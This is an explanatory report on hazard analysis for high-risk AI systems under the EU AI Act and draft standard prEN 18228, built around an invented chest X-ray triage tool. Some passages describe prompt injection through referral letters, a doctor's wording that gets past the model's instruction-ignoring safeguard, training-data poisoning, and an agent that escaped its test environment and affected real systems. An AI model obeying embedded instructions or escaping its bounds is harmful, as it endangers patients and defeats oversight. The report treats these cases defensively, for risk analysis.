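# Hazard analysis for AI systems: classifying failures, estimating risk and tracing controls

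## What a hazard analysis is, and what a provider must do

A hazard analysis is a systematic study of how a product could harm people. The team lists the ways harm could occur, estimates how likely and how severe each would be, and decides how to prevent it. Engineers have analysed aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices this way for decades. The practice is newer for AI systems, and the European Union will soon legally require it of providers of systems that the law classes as high-risk. A provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, bank or employer.

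### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm. It can cause harm only if a sequence of events leads to a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to the hazard, and even then harm may not follow.

Hot oil in a pan on a kitchen stove is a hazard. The situation becomes hazardous when the cook leaves the pan unattended on the front ring with its handle sticking out, and a small child reaches for it. If the pan tips and burns the child, the burn is the harm. The cook could have prevented the burn at several points, by baking the food instead of frying it, using the back ring, or putting a gate across the door. Cold water after the burn would limit the injury.

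The running example in this report is an invented AI system with invented figures. A hospital has a tool that ranks chest X-rays by urgency, so that radiologists read the most urgent ones first. One model scores the image. A language model extracts the patient's symptoms from the referral letter, in which a doctor asks for the X-ray and gives the reason. The tool uses both results to place the X-ray in the queue, and a radiologist still reads every image. The tool handles 100,000 X-rays a year, of which 1,000 (1%) show a collapsed lung. It flags 95% of those as urgent and does not flag the other 50, about one a week.

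The hazard here is a rank too low for the patient's condition. A patient arrives short of breath, and the X-ray shows only a thin rim of air around the lung. The image model gives a low score. The letter mentions a cough and a possible infection, so the language model does not raise it. The image goes far down the queue on a busy evening. The hazardous situation is a patient in the waiting area with a collapsed lung that nobody has noticed. If air keeps building up in the chest, it can press on the heart and kill the patient. But a nurse who sees the patient's oxygen level fall can intervene before the patient is harmed, so 50 misses do not mean 50 injuries.

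An analyst could also call the undetected lung itself the hazard. Either convention works if the team uses it throughout the hazard log, the maintained record that links each hazard to its causes, risk estimate, controls and evidence.

The draft European standard on the subject, prEN 18228, counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, as well as bodily injury, according to the definitions in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. The interference counts even if it causes no material loss and the person affected doesn't know of it. If staff at the company that supplies the language model opened referral letters without the patients' consent, each opened letter would be a harm. Damage to property or the environment counts when it can lead to harm to people. The four-part chain describes privacy harms less well than it describes burns. Once a stranger has opened the letter, the harm is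 complete and a nurse has no chance to step in, so the controls have to act earlier.

### Two meanings of risk

In product safety, risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A note in the draft, as iTeh Standards reproduces it, adds that the probability includes both exposure to the hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the X-ray tool, the risk depends both on how often it misses a collapsed lung and on how often hospital staff would notice the patient in time. A test on stored images can measure only the first of these.

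Many companies know a different definition of risk. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), a draft guide to machine learning in such devices, notes that the general AI standards ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23894 also follow this definition. The guide considers it useful for organisational or business risk, and contrasts it with the definition used in healthcare.

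The difference is whose loss counts. If the tool misses a collapsed lung, the patient dies, and nobody connects the death with the software, the provider's objectives hardly suffer. In the product-safety sense, though, the risk was extreme. A delayed product launch is a serious risk to the company but no risk to patients. The draft standard, *AI Risk Management* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, expressly excludes the management of risk faced by organisations from its scope. A provider therefore cannot simply rename its corporate risk register a hazard analysis, because each entry would have to identify people who could be harmed, and how.

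### Fault, error and failure

Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that people often use interchangeably. A fault is a flaw that can make a system go wrong, such as a line of code that sometimes attaches a referral letter to the wrong patient. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces when it is triggered, such as one patient's letter being stored in memory under another patient's name. A failure occurs when the system delivers incorrect service, in this case by showing the wrong rank on the radiologist's screen.

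A fault can lie dormant for years, and a good check can catch an error before it becomes a failure. If the software compares the patient number on the letter with the number on the image, it can reject a mismatch without anyone downstream noticing. In machine learning, "error" usually means a wrong output, so a "5% error rate" describes what reaches the user and doesn't identify which internal state went wrong.

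Failure and harm can each occur without the other. If the tool ranks an X-ray wrongly on a quiet night, when a radiologist reads every image within minutes, the error harms nobody. A patient can still be harmed after a correct ranking if the radiologist misreads the X-ray. The tool can also miss a collapsed lung even though every component works as designed, which engineers call a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction.

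### What Article 9 requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system, and Article 9 sets out what that involves. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, describes a continuous process over the system's whole life, which the provider must document and regularly update. The provider has to:

- identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
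- estimate and evaluate the risks in that use, and also under reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- evaluate further risks that come to light in data from monitoring after release;
- adopt measures targeted at the risks.

The intended purpose is the use, context and conditions for which the provider supplies the system. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose, deliberate or not, that can result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, a ward doctor misuses the X-ray tool in this way by treating a low rank as an all-clear and sending the patient home.

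The list mentions misuse in the step on estimation but not in the step on identification, and the final step refers only to risks identified in normal use. A provider would be unwise to rely on this gap in the literal text, because a later paragraph of the same article calls for reducing the risks "identified and evaluated" under all the steps, and the draft standard places foreseeable misuse under risk identification.

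Article 9 requires that the residual risk "associated with each hazard", meaning the risk that remains once the controls are in place, be acceptable, along with the overall residual risk of the system. It prescribes no method and does not mention a hazard log, but a provider cannot judge the risk from each hazard without a list of hazards. This is the clearest legal reason for doing the analysis in detail. The provider must also test the system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. For the X-ray tool, the team would have to decide, before looking at the results, what share of collapsed lungs the tool must flag. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect children or other vulnerable groups.

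The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. For example, it covers the risk that a low-ranked image waits indefinitely in a queue, because the provider could program a maximum wait, but it doesn't cover a hospital's shortage of radiologists.

### When the duty begins

Article 9 does not yet bind anyone. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. There are now two dates:

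| Why the system is high-risk | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Its use is on the list in Annex III, which includes hiring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| It is a product, or a safety component of a product, under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The X-ray tool would be a medical device, so it probably falls under Annex I and the later date. Its provider should still take legal advice, because Annex III, as adopted in 2024, also lists emergency patient triage systems.

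Under the amendment, a provider that has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date may keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, until the design changes significantly. This protection may not last long for software whose provider regularly retrains or replaces its models. The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that duties including Article 9 can be reduced there. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, so their makers cannot yet know exactly how much Article 9 will add to what they already do.

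### The draft standard, prEN 18228

Article 9 leaves the provider to work out how to do all this. A harmonised standard is meant to fill the gap: once its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding requirements. For Article 9 that standard will be EN 18228. So far it exists only as a draft, which the prefix "pr" marks. The contents list that CEN-CENELEC published in May 2026 gives the order of the process:

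1. **Preparation.** Management assigns responsibilities and competent staff, sets the criteria for acceptable risk (the draft requires objective criteria but fixes no levels), writes a plan and opens a risk management file.
2. **Risk analysis.** The team describes the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and the characteristics of the system that bear on risk. It then identifies hazards, "risk scenarios" and hazardous situations, and estimates the risks.
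3. **Risk evaluation.** It decides whether each risk is acceptable.
4. **Testing.** It writes a test plan, runs the tests, under real-world conditions where appropriate, and reports the results.
5. **Risk control.** It chooses controls in an order of preference, puts them in place, verifies them and evaluates the residual risk.
6. **Overall residual risk.** It judges the remaining risks together.
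7. **Review, release and monitoring.** It reviews the whole process, then collects information before and after release and acts on it.

The separate judgement of overall residual risk matters for the X-ray tool because reducing one risk can increase another. If the provider lowered the threshold for an urgent flag, the tool would miss fewer collapsed lungs, but more patients flagged by mistake would be seen ahead of patients with other dangerous conditions. Each hazard might look acceptable on its own even though the queue as a whole had become less safe.

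The cover of the draft carries a warning that it is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice. National bodies received it for comment on 7 May 2026, at the stage known as the enquiry. In Germany, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) set the public comment period from 11 September to 11 November. The catalogue entry at iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date, which would leave about eight months before the first deadline for high-risk systems. That date may slip, since the same entry shows that the enquiry began almost fifteen months after its due date of February 2025.

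CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that may save time by allowing AI standards to be published straight after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then be addressed in the next version. If prEN 18228 takes that route, the published text should stay close to the May draft, including its flaws, and a provider that starts work from the draft now will probably have little to redo.

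The draft is easily confused with EN 18286, a published standard that specifies a quality management system, covering how the provider's organisation handles governance, documentation and control over the life cycle. A provider can follow EN 18286 in full without identifying any hazards in its product. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard to Article 17 of the Act. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the standard's reference had appeared in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). Two days later, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, still listed it as the only harmonised standard under the Act.

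### Standards in particular sectors

Some industries have had their own risk management rules for years, and Article 9 lets a provider combine the article's requirements with risk management procedures that other EU law already demands. For medical devices the central standard is ISO 14971. It clearly influenced prEN 18228, and a device maker will recognise the plan, the file, the analysis, the evaluation, the controls and the judgement of overall residual risk. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), published in June 2026, gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, but it does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. Because the X-ray tool uses a language model to process referral letters, the whole tool would fall outside this guidance, and the provider would have to apply ISO 14971 without it.

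Carmakers use ISO 26262 for hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 21448 for hazards that arise without a malfunction. The basic standard in industrial control is IEC 61508, which covers the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems. A companion series on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet.

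## Four classes of failure and the borders between them

Carmakers divide hazards by whether a malfunction is involved, but AI systems need finer categories. If the X-ray tool ranks a collapsed lung too low, the cause might be a weak model, an unfamiliar scanner, a radiologist who has stopped checking low-ranked images, or an outsider who tampered with the training data. Each cause needs a different specialist and a different control.

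Four classes cover these cases, according to where the harmful sequence starts:

- A functional failure starts in the system's own function, meaning its specification, design, models, code or hardware. For example, the image model might work at too low a resolution to show a thin rim of air.
- A data-induced failure starts in the data that the provider used to train or test the system, or in the data that reach it in use. A hospital might buy a new scanner whose images look different from the training images.
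- An interaction-induced failure starts in the system's dealings with people or other systems. Radiologists might come to trust the ranking so much that they only glance at low-ranked images.
- Adversarial misuse starts in someone's intent to attack the system, get round its safeguards or do harm with it. An outsider might hide an instruction to the language model in a referral letter.

"Failure" is a loose word for some of this, since the functional class also includes functional insufficiencies, in which nothing has malfunctioned.

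Interaction failures need their own class because tests of the model alone can miss them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 documented incidents involving AI agents and concluded that the same model can fail differently at the same task, depending on how much it does between the points where a person steps in. A person who approves every step may be able to stop a mistake, but one who sees only the finished result has to undo it, if that is still possible.

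The four classes are a working scheme and do not come from a standard. ISO's draft guide to machine learning in medical devices is organized by topic, such as data management, unwanted bias, information security and training. The legal term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers more than one of the classes, since according to a note in the draft standard that iTeh Standards reproduces, such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. A provider could have foreseen both a ward doctor mistaking a low rank for an all-clear, which is an interaction-induced failure, and a doctor tricking the language model, which is adversarial misuse.

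### How published schemes divide failures

There is no single correct way to classify failures. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), which describes a way to build failure lists from records of AI agents at work, rejects the idea of a hidden correct taxonomy that researchers could recover. The published schemes serve different purposes, and each separates some failures that the others group together.

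*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), an early scheme from Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures by intent. It lists eleven intentional kinds, which an attacker causes, and six unintentional kinds, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The unintentional list includes changed conditions, corrupted images and incomplete testing, but has no entry for a person who misreads or over-trusts a result. The intentional list divides attacks much more finely than a single class of adversarial misuse would. In seven of the eleven, the attacker breaks no conventional access rule. For example, someone with a subtly altered X-ray submits it as a legitimate user would, so passwords and permissions alone won't stop the attack. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents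 a later scheme, which separates safety failures from security failures and novel failures from existing ones.

*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) sorts root causes along three axes. It calls these root causes "AI hazards", although a hazard log would list them as causes. The first axis is the life-cycle stage, from scoping to maintenance, which shows when to act. The second is the mode (technical, socio-technical or procedural), which shows how to act. The third is the level, which is either the AI software, where the developer is mainly responsible, or the whole application, where domain experts also have to be involved.

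The mode axis separates causes that the functional class groups together. A model may fit its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. This is a technical problem, and the team can measure it by comparing the model's performance on the two sets. A developer may also have picked an unsuitable kind of model. No metric can establish that, so Schnitzer and colleagues suggest asking the developer to justify the choice in writing. None of the three axes records intent, so a label that someone got wrong through carelessness and one that someone sabotaged could be classified the same way.

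*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes six mechanisms of harm based on cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents. CSET researchers closely studied more than 200 incidents, tracing the chain of events from the use of the AI system to the harm, and Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from the recurring patterns. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because it doesn't suit its setting. Since CSET had not chosen these incidents at random, Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200 incidents.

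AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 cases Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a system to do harm or had misused an ordinary one. The counts add up to more than 200 because several mechanisms can contribute to one incident. The database relies on journalism, and journalists are less likely to report a badly fitting rota system than a deepfake. The counts are therefore a poor guide to how often each mechanism occurs, and a provider should not use 89 in 200 as a probability. The study does show that incidents of all these kinds occur, and that measures aimed only at the model would neglect oversight failures and integration harm.

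Hoffmann's category "AI failures" includes errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, so it combines functional and data-induced failures. The four classes do not cover harm by design, because a provider carries out a hazard analysis to avoid harm.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts failures by the level at which they appear: technical components, the operational loop (in which an agent plans, acts and checks), the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and its governance. The distinction between loop and conduct is useful for systems that act. An agent fails in its loop if it skips a check and in its conduct if it does something outside its authority. Both would normally be functional failures under the four classes. The distinction hardly matters for the X-ray tool, which only sorts a queue, but it would if the provider let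 the tool order further scans.

Pan and colleagues call their levels complementary and expect a severe incident to span several of them. Their example is an incident with failures at all four levels. During security tests, an agent found a network route out of its test environment, continued past the intended limits and affected real systems, while the people running the tests supervised it too weakly.

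Applied to the X-ray tool, the schemes would give roughly these results:

| Event | Four classes | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Hoffmann | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image model works at too low a resolution | Functional | Unintentional | AI failure | Technical component |
| A new scanner changes the images | Data-induced | Unintentional | AI failure | Technical component |
| A radiologist accepts a wrong rank | Interaction-induced | Not listed | Failure of human oversight | Can contribute at several levels |
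| A hidden instruction in a letter changes the rank | Adversarial misuse | Intentional | Attack on an AI system | Operational loop or higher |

### Four hard cases

**Poisoned training data.** Suppose an outsider plants wrongly labelled X-rays in a public collection from which the provider trains its model. The data are bad, but someone corrupted them on purpose. Researchers have disagreed over how to classify a real case, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with Twitter users and became racist within hours. Siva Kumar and colleagues list it as a poisoning attack, and therefore as intentional. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, code it as accidental and originating in the concept or design. Both readings are defensible, since users fed the chatbot abuse and its designers had let strangers train it. Scott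 and Yampolskiy admit that such judgements are partly subjective.

For a hazard analysis, it is better to class deliberately corrupted training data as adversarial misuse, because its likelihood must be estimated differently from that of accidental labelling errors. The team can measure the rate of accidental errors by rechecking a sample. An attacker picks the errors that do the most damage and can adapt to the checks, so the error rate alone would give little warning of the harm. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Researchers made 8% of the training samples malicious, and the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients.

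An investigator who finds wrong labels after an incident may be unable to tell whether the mislabelling was accidental or deliberate. In borderline cases, Hoffmann assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. A provider assessing hazards in advance doesn't have to choose, because it can list the two kinds of mislabelling as separate hazards.

**Drift that the system causes itself.** Suppose radiologists overlook ten of the 50 collapsed lungs that the X-ray tool fails to flag each year, because they expect little from an image with a low rank. The provider then retrains the model with the radiologists' reports as labels, so those ten images are labelled normal. They make up only 1% of all collapsed lungs but a fifth of those the tool already misses, so the new model may do worse on such cases. If the provider also tests the tool against the reports, it will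 count 990 collapsed lungs, of which the tool flagged 950, so the detection rate will appear to have risen from 95% to 96%.

The labels went wrong because of how people responded to the ranking, although this looks like a data problem and the data team would probably notice it first. A useful test is whether the data would still have changed if the hospital had switched the tool off. A new scanner would have changed the images anyway, so that drift is data-induced. The ten wrong labels came from reliance on the tool, so they count as interaction-induced. Cleaning the data once would not stop the next batch of reports from going wrong in the same way.

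The provider has set up the language model to ignore instructions in referral letters. A junior doctor finds a wording that gets past this safeguard and adds it to a real letter to see what happens. The X-ray moves to the top of the queue, and a sicker patient waits longer.

Scott and Yampolskiy class cases like the doctor's, where the user meant no harm, as "intentional" rather than "malicious". Hoffmann limits misuse to malicious use, but counts evading safeguards as an attack. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) compares the user's intent with the designer's, under the headings use, misuse, abuse and disuse.

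The provider should not classify this case by the doctor's motive, because the software cannot detect it and the control that stops a saboteur's instruction has to stop this one too. The case belongs under adversarial misuse because the doctor set out to defeat a safeguard. Motive still matters when estimating likelihood, as a hospital probably has many more curious doctors than saboteurs. The ward doctor who relies on a low rank may also be knowingly ignoring the instructions, but isn't trying to defeat a safeguard, so that case stays under interaction.

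**A system can work as specified and still cause harm.** The X-ray tool correctly ranks a patient with a slow-growing tumour below every emergency. New emergencies arrive each day, so the image goes unread for weeks. Nothing has malfunctioned, and nobody has misused the tool.

Hoffmann would probably call this integration harm, but that category contains two different problems. In one of Hoffmann's examples, Starbucks used software to match staff shifts to predicted customer numbers. Workers got their shifts at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. The fault lay in what the software optimised, and Scott and Yampolskiy rate the same case as a design failure that was trivial to prevent. In another example, the Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that detects gunfire, in 2016. According to a later evaluation, it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice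 as many as before, and officers reached emergency callers more slowly. Even a detector that works well can overload a police force that has too few officers to follow up its alerts.

The Starbucks case is a functional failure, because a better specification would have prevented the harm in any branch. The ShotSpotter case is an interaction-induced failure, because the harm depended on how many officers the police force had and how it deployed them. The tumour patient's endless wait is also a functional failure, because any hospital with a backlog would run into it and the provider could specify a maximum wait.

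### One primary class, every cause

Many cases fit two classes, so the hazard log should give each entry one primary class, which determines who owns it, and list every cause, including those from other classes. Without a primary class, two teams share the entry, and each may assume the other is dealing with it. Listing only the causes from the primary class would leave out a cause and perhaps a control.

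The hard cases suggest choosing the primary class by the earliest event that departs from what the design assumes. "Where the sequence starts" is too imprecise because every cause has an earlier one. For example, a failure traced to a dataset could be traced further back to the person who chose it, and then to whoever hired that person.

- If the system's own parts behave differently from what the design assumes, the primary class is functional failure.
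- If the data differ from what the design assumes, it is data-induced failure.
- If people or other systems behave differently, without anyone trying to defeat the system or do harm, it is interaction-induced failure.
- If someone does try, it is adversarial misuse.
- If everything went as assumed and harm still followed, the specification is at fault, and the primary class is functional failure.

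In the case of the ten wrong labels, the earliest departure from the design is the radiologist's hasty reading. The tool's misses came first, but the design allows for 50 misses a year and relies on a radiologist to catch them.

The rule also works on a case from Hoffmann's study that does not fit neatly into one class. A testing company used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a UK visa. The software flagged 97% of the recordings. The company declared a test invalid only if two members of staff agreed, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. No sensible design assumes that 97% of candidates cheat, so the primary class is functional failure and the developers own the entry. The same entry lists the reviewers' deference as an interaction-induced cause with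 its own control, such as an alarm when the share of flagged tests is implausibly high.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies* instead sorts failures by where the remedy lies, which has the advantage of making the people who can fix a problem responsible for it. This is harder to apply in a hazard analysis, where the team often hasn't chosen the remedy yet and may need several. Poisoned training data, for example, might call for checks on the source of the images, a more robust training method and a contract with the supplier. Remedies are a good basis for assigning the individual controls, but the primary class determines who is responsible for the whole entry.

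The provider also needs an owner with the right skills for each class. ISO's draft guide recommends that a device maker's risk team include people who know machine learning, IT, IT security, testing, usability and clinical work. Security in particular needs its own specialists. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* explains that safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to protect the system from hostile surroundings.

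Teams also have to decide when two entries in a hazard log describe the same failure. When Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into 12 kinds of failure, they split a category if the actions open to the user differed between incidents, and merged categories that described the same breakdown from different positions. Teams can do the same. "The radiologist overlooked the image" and "the tool gave no warning that it was unsure" may be two views of one event. A radiologist who had no time to check and one who saw no reason to check need separate entries, because an on-screen warning would help only the second.

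### Does a fixed list help or blind the analyst?

The main argument for fixed classes is that they help a team find all the hazards. People tend to find the hazards they know how to look for, and a team of machine learning engineers will readily think of weak models. For this reason, Schnitzer and colleagues build their method on a list of known causes, and they point to the EU's machinery directive, whose Annex I does the same for machines. With four classes, a gap is easy to see. If the log for the X-ray tool has forty functional entries and none for interaction, the team has probably not talked to a radiologist.

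Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that a small set of categories can cover a field. They randomly sampled 280 of the 2,775 database records that their search had left out and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted their existing 12 categories. This is not conclusive, since researchers who already have 12 categories may be inclined to make new cases fit. The four classes would pass such a test by definition, because anything that fits nowhere else counts as a functional failure. A team can therefore classify every hazard it finds and still have missed some.

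Critics object that sorting failures into classes hides those caused by a combination of parts. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single part appears to have failed, so specialists who each review one part could all report that theirs was fine. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that little work had gone into methods for analysing the hazards of AI systems as a whole.

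The X-ray tool shows how large the error can be. Suppose separate tests find that the image model misses 10% of collapsed lungs and that the language model misses 20% of these patients when reading their letters. A team that assumes the two failures are independent will multiply the rates and expect the tool to miss 2%, or 20 patients a year. But the tool misses 50. A small amount of trapped air tends to cause mild symptoms, so patients whose X-rays look almost normal often have letters that sound harmless. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying failure rates this way in multi-agent systems without evidence that the parts fail independently.

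The objection is sound if the provider uses the classes to divide up the work, but much weaker if the whole team applies all four classes to each scenario. *Left shifting analysis* recommends something similar, treating several general taxonomies as "lenses" on the same interaction. No single lens gives a complete view, but together they make analysts question assumptions they hadn't noticed. A team can also go through the classes in pairs, of which there are only six, and ask what could go wrong if both kinds of cause were present. By pairing data with interaction, for example, it might discover the retraining problem before it has any wrong labels.

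Pairs of failures within a single class also need attention, because the image model and the language model can both perform poorly even without bad data, careless users or attackers. A list of causes can show a combination only after someone has thought of it, so to find the others, the team needs methods that follow the whole sequence of events, whichever classes it involves.

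## Methods for finding hazards: FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and STPA

Industry uses more than 100 techniques for safety analysis, but analysts regularly apply only a few of them, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015). Four of the best known differ mainly in where the analyst starts:

- In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with one part of the system, lists the ways it could fail and works out the effects.
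- In hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), the analyst starts with a step or a flow in the system and considers how it could deviate from the design.
- In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with a harmful event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.
- In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst starts with the losses to prevent and looks for commands and decisions that could bring them about.

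### FMEA: from a part to its effects

The US armed forces formalised FMEA in 1949, and the aerospace, car and healthcare industries later took it up, as Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) recount in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*. People who know the system fill in a table, with a row for each way a part could fail:

1. They list the functions of the part, or the steps of a process.
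2. For each function they list the failure modes, meaning the particular ways in which it could go wrong.
3. They describe the effect of each failure mode and score its severity.
4. They identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur.
5. They list the existing controls and score how likely these are to catch the problem.
6. They rank the rows, traditionally by multiplying the three scores into a risk priority number, and decide what to do about the worst ones.

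The second step relies most on imagination, so prompts help. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) uses four: a function can fail completely, work only partly, do too much, or do something unintended. In the X-ray tool, the language model should raise an image's rank when the referral letter reports an urgent symptom. It might instead raise no ranks, miss symptoms that the doctor abbreviated, raise the rank for every letter that mentions the chest, or read "no chest pain" as chest pain.

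A row for the image model could look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Score the X-ray for signs of a collapsed lung |
| Failure mode | Score too low when the rim of air is thin |
| Effect | The image goes far down the queue and the patient waits with an unnoticed collapsed lung |
| Cause | The model works on a shrunken image in which the rim is barely a pixel wide |
| Existing controls | The language model may raise the rank; a radiologist reads every image |
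| Action | Retrain at higher resolution and test separately on small collapsed lungs |

The row is useful because it is specific. If the team had written "the model is inaccurate", nobody would know what to change. But the row also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the team considers one failure at a time. The language model is listed here as a control, while another row of the same table lists the ways it fails, and the procedure doesn't require the team to consider the two rows together.

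The result also depends on where the team begins, and Younus and colleagues describe two approaches. Under the international standard IEC 60812, analysts begin with the components and trace effects upwards. This works for mature products but can reveal a problem so late that the redesign is expensive. Under AIAG-VDA, the joint manual of the American and German car industries, analysts begin with failures of the whole system and work down. For the X-ray tool, a team could work down from "the queue shows the wrong order" before it had chosen an image model.

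### HAZOP: guide words for a flow

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry of the 1970s, where engineers used it to study what flows through pipes. The underlying assumption is that problems arise only when something deviates from the intended design. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe four basic steps:

1. The organisation sets the scope and forms a team of experts.
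2. The team divides the system into nodes, which are its functional elements, and draws the flows between them.
3. It combines each node's attributes with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "part of", "as well as", "other than", "early" and "late". Each meaningful combination is a deviation.
4. For each deviation it identifies the hazards, the causes and possible remedies.

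Data flow through the X-ray tool much as liquids flow through a chemical plant. Here are five guide words applied to the flow of referral letters from the hospital's records to the language model:

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | No letter arrives | The rank depends on the image alone |
| Part of | Only the start of the letter arrives | The model never sees symptoms further down |
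| As well as | Last year's letter arrives with the new one | The model treats old symptoms as current |
| Other than | Another patient's letter arrives | The wrong patient moves up the queue |
| Late | The letter arrives after the tool has ranked the image | The image stays low unless the tool ranks it again |

The HAZOP guide word "part of" might lead the team's IT specialist to point out that the interface cuts off any text after 2,000 characters. Letters from one clinic begin with a long list of medicines, so the sentence about sudden breathlessness never reaches the language model. The model processes the text it receives correctly, and the interface works as its manual describes. The sending system could transmit the length of the letter, and the tool could treat a shortened letter as unread and alert the staff.

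An engineer testing the language model on complete letters would never see this problem. The guide words draw attention to the connection between two systems, which often neither system's team is responsible for. But they only work for flows on the diagram. If a ward doctor sometimes phones the radiologist to say that a patient is getting worse, and nobody has drawn that call, the HAZOP team won't ask what happens when the doctor can't get through.

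### Fault trees: from an event back to its causes

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divide it into four steps. The analyst chooses a harmful event as the root, then identifies the events that could cause it and joins them with logic gates. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them must occur together. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way until only basic events remain. Finally, the analyst finds the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the root event.

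A small tree for the X-ray tool has one gate of each kind:

- **Root event:** the X-ray of a patient with a collapsed lung is far down the queue. **OR gate:**
  - The queue software puts a correctly flagged image in the wrong place.
  - Both models miss the case. **AND gate:**
    - The image model gives a low score.
    - The language model finds nothing urgent in the letter.

This tree has two minimal cut sets. One contains only the software error, so that error alone is enough to cause the top event. The other contains both model failures.

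The analyst can also calculate probabilities. Take the earlier miss rates of 10% for the image model and 20% for the language model, and suppose that the second rises to 50% among the patients whom the image model misses. For the AND gate, the analyst multiplies the first probability by the second probability given that the first event has happened:

P(both miss) = P(image model misses) × P(language model misses, given that the image model misses) = 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

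That accounts for the 50 patients a year whom the tool doesn't flag.

For the OR gate, suppose that the software misplaces one in 10,000 correctly flagged images. This would affect about 0.1 patients a year among the 950 flagged, raising the total from 50 to 50.1. A short cut set deserves attention because there is no second safeguard to prevent the harm, but it isn't necessarily the most likely route to harm.

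Shared causes can make an AND gate misleading. Suppose both models run on one server and the tool gives unscored images a low rank. A server failure would then disable both models, so the cut set would contain one event instead of two. An analyst can find this by writing "server fails" under both branches. A very small amount of trapped air is harder to represent because it makes both misses more likely without making either certain. The tree's logic doesn't show this effect, so the analyst has to include it in the probabilities.

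### STPA: from losses to unsafe decisions

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA in the 2000s because many accidents in complex systems happened without any part breaking. STPA treats safety as a problem of control. People, organisations and machines give commands to one another, and accidents happen when those commands are wrong for the circumstances. The method has four steps.

In the first step of STPA, the team decides which losses it wants to prevent and identifies the hazards that can lead to them. For the X-ray tool, one loss is the death or injury of a patient, and the hazard is a rank too low for the patient's condition. A loss can involve anything a stakeholder values, including a company's reputation, so a provider using STPA for Article 9 has to mark which losses are harms to people.

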